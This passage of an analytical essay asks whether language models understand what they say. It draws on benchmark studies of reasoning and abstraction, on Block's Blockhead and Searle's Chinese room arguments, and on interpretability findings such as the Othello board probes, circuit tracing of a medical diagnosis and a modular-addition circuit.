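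A more obvious weakness is that the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The incoherence results suggest that training in written reasoning removed much of one problem, but the self-grading test showed no such improvement. In that test, a model made up questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, wrote subtly wrong answers as well, and then graded both kinds. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 25% of cases, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, the related model without that reasoning training.

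Newer studies have found the same kind of gap with other methods. *CORE* (2025) asked models to describe the concepts involved in mathematics exercises they had failed, and they could usually do so accurately. Missing knowledge was therefore not the cause of most failures, but because the study started from failures, it doesn't show how often knowing a concept leads to success. *KLEAR* (2026) is better suited to measuring that. It rewrote Korean test questions so that they needed the same knowledge but progressively more application of it. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37% of three Korean models' errors at the lowest of three levels and 77% at the highest. Supplying the knowledge in the question fixed most errors at the middle level, but left accuracy at the highest level between 63% and 94%, depending on the model.

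Queloz and Beckmann accept that such gaps exist but dispute the word "illusion". Potemkin's fronts were supposed to have nothing behind them, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and detect the bad rhyme. They suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge but that this knowledge did not control what it wrote. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the knowledge was inactive when the model wrote "soft" or whether something else in the model overrode it.

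If a model has only a front, reminding it to use what it has said shouldn't help much, but if it has knowledge that it fails to use, a reminder should often be enough. The evidence favours Queloz and Beckmann, at least in part. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models state a character's beliefs with how well they use them, for instance to predict what the character will do. It found a substantial gap on some tests, and helping the models as they answered closed part of it. In *KLEAR*, adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy at the highest level for all eight models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. It seems fair to reply that a model that needs this much prompting does not understand very well, but that objection concerns the degree of understanding and does not support the claim that the model has only a front.

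### Finding the likeness that matters

Any two things are alike in many ways, so comparing them well means finding the similarity that matters. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a small test of this skill: if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they see that the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), one group found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on such puzzles. Other researchers then varied the puzzles in ways that made no difference to people's success, and the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell.

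One way to vary letter-string analogies is to alter the alphabet. Suppose the letters now run g, r, a, k, t, m, p. If gra changes to grk, then ktm should change to ktp. The relation is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, so anyone who grasped it there can find it again by reading along the new one, but a system that had learnt only that d often follows abc could not. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old, but they led researchers to ask what a correct answer depends on.

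Beger and colleagues studied this question in stronger models, using coloured grids in place of letters. The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In late 2024 a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% on one set of these puzzles, depending on how much computation it could use. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

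Beger, Melanie Mitchell and their colleagues examined whether models reached their answers through the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and asked each model for its rule as well as its grid. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear from a group of several, and a human participant gave that as the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

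With medium reasoning effort and the ability to run code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. That share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The 7% figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

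People saw coloured pictures, while the models received rows of digits. People given digits might also be tempted to sort them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in models relied on scores from the same rows of digits, so the shortcuts undermine those claims whatever people would have done with digits.

When the models received pictures, the pattern was reversed, and their rules captured the intended idea more often than their grids were right. For o3, 40% of the rules captured the idea but only 29% of the grids were right, and for Gemini the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often struggled even to tell how many rows and columns a grid had. The grid scores alone would therefore understate o3's ability at abstraction with pictures and overstate it with digits.

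Gemini's rule is evidence of poor understanding because it fails on other grids. Being unintended isn't enough, since a mathematician who finds an unexpected route to a theorem may understand it better than anyone. One test grid per puzzle often won't reveal such failures, so Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles of this kind and tested models on ten new grids for each of 1,600 puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

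If a model had a 63% chance of solving any grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models did better than that, so they must have found rules that work on every grid for a fair number of puzzles, and rules that work on only some grids for many others. They did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid and worst on counting, where the top score was 33%. The study tested only models that anyone can download and run, which are smaller and weaker than the leading commercial ones.

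### New problems and slight variations

When a model fails a new version of an old problem, researchers can misjudge which ability it lacks. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what that person believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often failed this one, and Ullman doubted that such models could represent beliefs. Later researchers found that many of the errors occurred because the model had not worked out that people can see through a transparent bag. When they stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

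Chollet and his colleagues have made the ARC puzzles harder to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small interactive environments, similar to video games without instructions, where the solver has to work out what to do. When it came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

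Within the year, new results showed that the scores of March 2026 had not proved language models unable to cope with unfamiliar situations. Astra's two scores differed by almost 30 points, although only the apparatus around the network had changed, so it matters which system we are asking about. The two companies' models can be compared only on the standard scores, where Fable did better.

Mathematical research provides another kind of evidence, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a new theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long asked whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. An OpenAI project has now proved a blowup result with the help of AI, and a computer has checked the proof. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta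 and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the complex skills that models have mastered. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so fluent writing can't make a faulty proof pass. Whatever produced the proof must have combined known methods to solve a problem nobody had solved, which is generalisation. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model alone, since people took part in the work.

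Li and colleagues mention the result because the same kind of model can fail at something as simple as multiplication. To measure how common such lapses are, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each varying the names, order or layout of a single problem. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

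The main measure is built from a consistency score for each question, which is the chance that four attempts drawn from the model's six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this chance is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on that question, but a consistency score of only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family is the product of the consistency scores of its four questions, so a low score on one question greatly lowers the score for the whole family.

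The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. If errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, a model that scored 97% on single tries would have scored about 61% on the strict measure. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. This supports the ability account more than random lapses would, because it means that testing can find the limits of a model's competence.

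Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs may understand counting well but perceive them poorly, much as o3 could state the right rule for a puzzle and then draw the wrong grid.

Kelly and colleagues' own human data complicate their presentation of the results as a failure on tasks that people find easy. Four people attempted each of the original questions with only pen and paper. On the questions that made it into the test, they were right 91% of the time, which is lower than the single-try scores of the five best models, even though the test excluded every question that more than one of the four people got wrong. No person was asked the same question several times, so there is no human score on the strict measure. The test also isn't a random sample of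 easy tasks, because a question could qualify only if at least one of five leading models had already failed it. The results show that models which help to prove theorems still fail some elementary tasks, but not that people are more consistent.

### Finding faults

The leading models have made the least visible progress in critique, though there is also less evidence about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least 60% about once in thirty attempts, so this is weak evidence of any ability. Three months later, Sarah Wang tested three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse.

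These results came in the same month as Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. An ARC environment shows the solver when it has succeeded, while a research proposal may take years to prove good or bad. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers they can check, but they have no such check for judgement about research. The test itself may also partly explain the low scores. If people agree with the experts only 77% of the time, the choice between some of the pairs is probably a matter of taste, as the test's name suggests.

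Logic offers a cleaner test, since a step in a proof either follows or doesn't. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examines whether models write circular proofs, in which a claim is used to support itself. Of 154 proofs by Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, 64 were circular. So were 16 of 138 by Claude Opus 4.1, but only 1 of 114 by GPT-5 and 1 of 104 by Grok-4. Anyone who checks where each step comes from will notice this fault, and some models from 2025 had almost stopped making it.

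Another task in the study is closer to critique. The model receives a proof with a gap and must either fill the gap or indicate that nothing can fill it. Some models supplied a step even when no valid one existed. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the plausible step hides a real fault in the argument.

Li and colleagues compared 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, to study how models and people monitor their own reasoning. When people were getting a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to become disjointed, and they commented more on their own uncertainty. The models' wrong reasoning stayed almost as orderly as their correct reasoning. On loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, the models also monitored themselves less than people did. Examiners rely on the fact that a candidate who is lost usually sounds lost,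 but with a language model they have to check the argument itself.

In the same study, the strongest models did better when they were told which steps successful reasoners take with a given kind of problem. Their accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 19 on dilemmas. Weaker models got worse with the same instructions. The strongest models could evidently carry out the steps but had failed to choose them on their own.

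### Which capacities go together

Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring one capacity from another because they think "cross-capacity integration" is weaker in language models than in people. The term covers both whether the capacities occur together and whether they draw on the same knowledge. Researchers can use behavioural tests to observe directly only whether the capacities occur together.

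Some of these abilities do occur together. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid a model produced matched the rule it gave, whether or not the rule was right. Models trained to reason are also much more consistent than GPT-4o between writing examples and judging them, at least when they judge their own work.

Explaining an answer and finding it are less closely linked, and a model can fail at either while succeeding at the other. *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?* (2026) tests models on picture riddles in which a clue leads to the answer through a chain of associations. A picture of a monk, for example, suggests the "wooden fish", a hollow block that Buddhist monks strike while chanting, which in turn suggests wood. On one riddle, GPT-5.5 found the answer and described the whole chain, but when the researchers gave it the answer and asked only for an explanation,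 its fluent response missed the intended link. On another, none of the ten models found the answer, but the strongest could reconstruct both chains once they were told it.

Neither stating something nor using it is consistently harder for language models. In the study of characters' beliefs, models scored much higher for stating beliefs than for using them on one test, and slightly higher on another. On a third, Qwen scored 7 points higher for using beliefs than for stating them. This result would be unexpected if models were simply better at talking than at doing, as the picture of the sham village suggests.

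The design of the original Potemkin study cannot show that defining a concept and using it are unconnected in language models. Testing whether a correct definition makes correct use more likely requires comparing cases where the definition was right with cases where it was wrong, and only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. If the definitions had been harder, the researchers might have found that models use a concept much worse when they define it badly, or that they use it equally well either way.

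*PotARCin* (2026), which applies the Potemkin idea to ARC puzzles, addresses a related problem. It tests five different uses of each rule, including stating the rule as a working program and applying it to a new grid. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each, with independent errors, will succeed at all five only 59% of the time, even if its grasp of the rule is consistent, because the five probabilities multiply. *PotARCin* therefore compares the model's score with its score when a single use is tested the same number of times, and counts only the additional shortfall as evidence that the model can use a rule in some ways but not others. Applying the same test to people would show how much of that shortfall is specific to language models.

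## Why identical answers can come from different processes

The tests described so far score a model's answers or compare them with one another. Even if a model passed all of them, and explained, compared, generalised and critiqued as well as any expert, many philosophers would still want to know how it produced its answers before they agreed that it understood anything.

Two imaginary systems from Chen and colleagues show on a small scale why identical answers can come from different processes. LOOK-UP, which uses a list of measured falls, scored 83%, and EQUATION, which uses the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², scored 76%. The example raises the question of which system understands falling.

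LOOK-UP and EQUATION give the same answers to many questions. For a steel ball that falls for two seconds, both give about 19.6 metres. LOOK-UP retrieves a distance that someone measured and recorded, while EQUATION calculates half of 9.8 times two squared. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP gives nothing unless someone measured that time as well. EQUATION can be adapted to the Moon by changing g from 9.8 to 1.6, whereas LOOK-UP would need new measurements made there.

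Most people will conclude that EQUATION understands falling better, despite its lower score. But Chen and colleagues point out that if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. That might give it a narrow understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity.

None of this yet shows that the process itself matters, because EQUATION can also answer more questions, which counts in its favour on the ability account. To separate process from ability, we need a list with no gaps.

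### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a list for conversation. He was arguing against a refined version of Turing's idea, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, not only to what an examiner happens to ask. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever, so his argument applies fairly directly to understanding.

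1. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A large team with enough time could therefore list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list to reply sensibly to anything an examiner typed for an hour.
4. That machine would have no intelligence.
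5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system arrives at its replies.

The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, works by matching the conversation so far against stored ones. When the examiner types a greeting, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with that greeting, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the examiner replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

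The argument depends most on the claim that Blockhead has no intelligence, or, as Block puts it, "the intelligence of a toaster". If Blockhead makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man seems a genius until someone notices what he is doing. But Block thinks the machine is stupid because all it does is find a match, not because its replies are borrowed. It would be just as stupid if the list had come about by a cosmic accident and nobody had written any of it.

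Block thinks that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence behind its solutions would be its own rather than its programmers', just as a child's solutions are the child's own however hard the parents worked. Language models are closer to such a machine than to Blockhead in one respect, because their developers write only a tiny share of the replies.

Block admits that he can't say what richer kind of processing intelligence needs. He doesn't have to, just as someone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a correct definition. His argument rules out only one way of producing answers, and he denies that intelligent beings must work as we do. If we had traded and exchanged films with Martians for years, and then learnt that they reason by quite different steps, it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never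 been intelligent.

### How long the list would be

Suppose a text can sensibly continue in 20 ways at each token and runs for 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. There are then 20¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts, which is roughly 10¹³⁰¹.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one entry on each atom, the list could cover texts of 61 steps. With a trillion entries, about as many as a very large model has weights, it could cover texts of nine steps. Block's own rough figure for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The list can be shorter, because the machine needs only one reply to each thing the examiner might type. But if half of the 1,000 steps are the examiner's, that still leaves about 10⁶⁵⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms.

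Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but replies that it only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe where matter could store unlimited information. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as this capacity.

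The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to consider defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the task gets longer. This seems to exclude Blockhead. But it is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted Block's main conclusion. Block also doubts that people would meet this condition, because human thinking may only delay exponential growth for long enough to be useful.

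No physical system could get through a long, open conversation by look-up alone, and this impossibility matters much more when the question is whether an actual system understands. A language model that copes with whatever people type must compute its replies from something vastly smaller than a full look-up list, and in that sense it must compress. EQUATION is a compressed LOOK-UP, since one line of algebra replaces any number of entries. Millière and Buckner accordingly deny that language models are literal Blockheads, and cite evidence that the models can memorise only a limited amount.

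However, a system can compress without understanding. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A version of ELIZA takes about 200 lines of code, which is extreme compression, but the program had no grasp of fathers or fear. A language model could in principle be an enormous collection of such tricks, plus some memorised passages and general procedures.

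The calculation also does not rule out look-up on short, fixed tests. The answers to a few hundred published questions fit in a small file, so a model could pass by retrieving them, although it could not answer an afternoon of new questions that way.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), appeared shortly before Block's paper and describes a different case in which good answers come without understanding. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He also has rules, in English, for sending out certain shapes when certain other shapes come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions" about the story, and the shapes he sends back "answers".

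One of the stories might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but native speakers infer that he didn't. Asked the same question, Searle follows his rules and sends out the characters for "no". His answers are as good as theirs, although he doesn't know that the story involves a hamburger. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

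According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. He argues that the whole system is then inside the man, who still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders say that the man then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only squiggles that follow other squiggles.

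The weakest step here is from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in him does". Suppose he had memorised a chess program that writes its moves as strings of digits. He wouldn't know that he was playing chess, but a game of chess would still be going on. Searle could reply that understanding differs from playing chess because it requires grasping what the symbols refer to. That may be true, but the man's ignorance doesn't show it, so Searle would need a separate argument.

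Our intuitions about the Chinese room may not be reliable at the scale of a language model. If the model used a trillion weights for each token, with one multiplication per weight, a man doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to be confident about what such a process understands by picturing a man with a book.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with things in the world. Searle says this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. The history account addresses whether a system's connections with the world can give its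 words meaning even if nobody inside it knows about them.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have undermined Searle's Chinese room argument. A model gives each word a position in a space of thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree", and a model that accepts images can also connect the word "apple" with an apple in front of a camera. The rules in Searle's room contain no such map of meanings. This is a fair criticism of how Searle pictured programs, which suited the AI of 1980, but it doesn't refute his argument, because the positions are lists of numbers and the man in the room could do arithmetic with them without knowing what they stood for.

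Searle and Block reach different conclusions, although people often treat their arguments as the same. Block concludes that intelligence depends on the kind of processing. He thinks Blockhead's processing is too poor for intelligence, but that a machine with richer processing might be intelligent. He even accepts that some systems in which people shuffle symbols would be intelligent. Searle writes that the possibility of two machines giving the same answers on different principles is "not the point at all". He concludes that no program is enough for understanding, not even one that simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thinks machines can understand, because he regards brains as machines, but he attributes the brain's understanding to its physical and chemical powers.

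If Block is right, we have to examine a language model's processing to find out whether it understands, but if Searle is right, nothing we discovered about its program could show that it does. Block's conclusion is easier to defend because he needs only one clear case of good answers without intelligence, whereas Searle has to generalise from a man in a room to every possible program.

### Convincing answers and their source

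Blockhead's replies would convince almost anyone, so readers cannot infer what produced an answer from how persuasive it is. They can judge only its persuasiveness from the text. A study of philosophers shows how much judgements of an answer's persuasiveness and its source can differ in practice.

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years, though a few dropped out. The participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish a person from a model. Eleven philosophers with doctorates and the then-current OpenAI model wrote answers. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, rigour and originality, without knowing who had written them.

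| Year | Model | Average rating of the model's answers | Average rating of the philosophers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six qualities, even originality (3.8 against 3.6). But in yearly interviews, the participants first dismissed AI, then found it a useful assistant, and then denied on principle that it could think philosophically. One professor granted that a model can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself", the world as it is apart from our experience. She asked whether the model could feel cut off from that world, as people do when life frustrates them.

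A version of the study published in 2026 describes this divergence as a failure to adjust expectations as the technology improved. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, mentions that the philosophers may have changed their standards to defend their profession, or that the experience may have made them think harder about what they value in philosophy. Weinberg suspects some of both.

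The ratings and the interviews don't have to conflict. A blind rating hides a text's source, so a philosopher can, without contradiction, rate a model's answer above a colleague's and still doubt that the model understood it. But some interview comments were about the texts themselves. In 2024 one participant complained that the model spliced concepts together without a coherent path between them, and a year later coherence was the model's best score. An opinion like that should change when the ratings do. The professor's remark about Kant concerns experience, so no rating of a text could confirm or refute it.

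The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each philosopher answered one question while the model answered all of them, so the averages partly compare answers to different questions. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, which may have been too little to motivate their best work. Because the researchers started a new session for every question, nobody could challenge the model's answers. One participant had argued with a model about free will, which is closer to Turing's oral examination than blind rating is, and reported that the model returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

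Readers can sometimes tell the source of a text from its style. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%. Even if they had identified every author correctly, this would not have shown whether the author had worked out the justification or retrieved it from memory.

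### If every possible answer is right

Suppose a model would answer every possible question correctly, including every follow-up and objection. Anyone who still denied that it understood would have to explain what purpose the denial served. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to say it knew the language as we have to say so of a person, however different its mechanisms.

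Block would say that it marks the difference between Blockhead and a thinker. This persuades people who already share his intuition about Blockhead, but someone can say without contradiction that Blockhead understands. A reply that doesn't depend on the intuition is that nobody knows that every possible answer from a model is right. People have seen some of them and have to decide whether to trust the next one.

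Knowing the process can help them decide. An engineer who knew only the two test scores would choose LOOK-UP over EQUATION. An engineer who knew how the systems worked would choose EQUATION for any time missing from the list, and would know when not to rely on it. For a fall of ten seconds the formula gives 490 metres, but a skydiver falls only about 300 because the air slows the fall. The engineer could predict this error from the formula, which has no term for air resistance, but not from the score of 76%.

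Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who asks a model what is causing an unusual patient's illness. The model's record with similar patients is a poor substitute for knowing how it produces its answers, because which patients count as similar depends on the cause she is asking about. Queloz and Beckmann argue that past successes can support trust in a new case only if something persists from the old cases to the new one, and that she must therefore look at the process that produces the answers.

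This is too strict as a general rule. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and they were right to, because the drugs had worked on so many patients. A good record is enough when the next case is like the earlier ones, but it gives much less support in unusual cases, which are often the ones where people most want help.

A defender of the ability account can accept the argument from trust, so showing that the process is part of understanding itself still requires a case like Blockhead. Looking at the process helps only if we can make sense of what we find. That is easier for EQUATION, which is one line of algebra, than for a large language model, which may have a trillion weights that nobody wrote.

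## What has been found inside language models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, change some of them partway through and see how this affects the answer. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a living brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, have used this access to find procedures as orderly as EQUATION and shortcuts nearly as crude as ELIZA's, sometimes in the same network.

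### Features and how to test them

A model's layers share an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, 1,600 numbers give a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Particular directions in this space often stand for a thing or a property, and researchers call these directions features. The further the point lies in such a direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as involving that thing or property.

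*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), an earlier paper by the philosophers of the relay jury, describes how a team at Anthropic tested a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded when a text named the bridge in any of several languages, when it mentioned "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model received a picture of the bridge. A feature for bridges in general would have done the same, so the team checked that this one reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate. They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", instead of its normal reply that it has no physical form.

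The last step matters most, because activity can accompany a process without contributing to it. A car's exhaust pipe gets hot whenever the engine runs, but heating the pipe won't move the car. If changing a feature changes the output in the way we would expect from its label, the feature helps produce that output.

A model needs many more features than it has neurons, the simple units it consists of. It can fit them in because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another. In this arrangement, known as superposition, activating one feature slightly activates others that overlap with it, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Looking at neurons one at a time therefore reveals little. To separate the features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's internal state from a large stock of candidate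 features, using only a few at once. They then label each candidate by the texts that activate it most. Researchers still dispute how well this works, since a candidate may be a fragment of a real feature or a quirk of the data.

### A board inside a network

When researchers know which feature they are looking for, they can use a simpler tool, the linear probe. The probe calculates a score, w · x + b, where x is the model's internal state, w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive score means the feature is present. Researchers set w and b using labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

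In the best-known probing experiments, researchers looked for a game board inside a network. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on written lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players trap each other's discs and flip them to their own colour. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network produced legal moves even in games with openings the team had left out of training. A list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square, because a single move can flip discs in several directions. Linear probes for black and white discs failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes could read the whole board almost perfectly.

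Both teams also altered the network's internal board, for instance by flipping a disc, and the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. It therefore had what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of a situation that it updates and uses. However, Beckmann and Queloz report that the network seemed to rely on the board less towards the end of a game, and that it also had rules of thumb, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

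### Tracing a diagnosis

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method that can find unexpected features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones on a given prompt, and drew the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by altering the features in Claude itself. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the technique.

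For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer, although the graph also contained such a link.

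Queloz and Beckmann take a medical case from the same study that is closer to the problem of their imagined doctor. In the prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to choose one other symptom for the doctor to ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that is not named in the prompt.

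The graph showed that the symptoms in the prompt activated a preeclampsia feature, which then activated features for the signs that would confirm the disease. This differs from simple association, which could have led Claude to the same answer if texts that mention these symptoms also tend to mention vision. The symptoms also activated features for a rival explanation, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, Claude's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits the rival explanation.

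Knowing this would give a doctor a better reason to trust this particular answer than any benchmark score could. The trace does not show how much Claude represents about the disease. A medical student who had learnt from flashcards which symptoms go with preeclampsia would also use the name of the disease to reach the answer, without knowing why the disease affects the eyes. To find out how much Claude represents, researchers would have to trace its answers to other questions, such as what a drug that lowers blood pressure would and wouldn't relieve.

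### Adding on circles

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure, and it can cover far more cases than a link between particular features. The most fully explained circuit performs modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer only on examples of sums on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn.

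The network turned each number into an angle on a circle. If 113 makes a full turn, the number a becomes the angle θₐ = 2πa/113, and adding two numbers becomes turning through one angle and then the other. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and gets those of the combined angle from the rules taught in school trigonometry:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

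It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It never has to subtract 113, because full turns don't change the cosine.

On one circle this is too imprecise, because the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. The network therefore used five circles that turn at different speeds and added up the scores. Two are enough to show the effect. Take the circle above and a second one that turns 40 times as fast:

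| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 78 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The number 13 is hard to distinguish from 14 on the slow circle and from 78 on the fast circle, but only 13 scores well on both.

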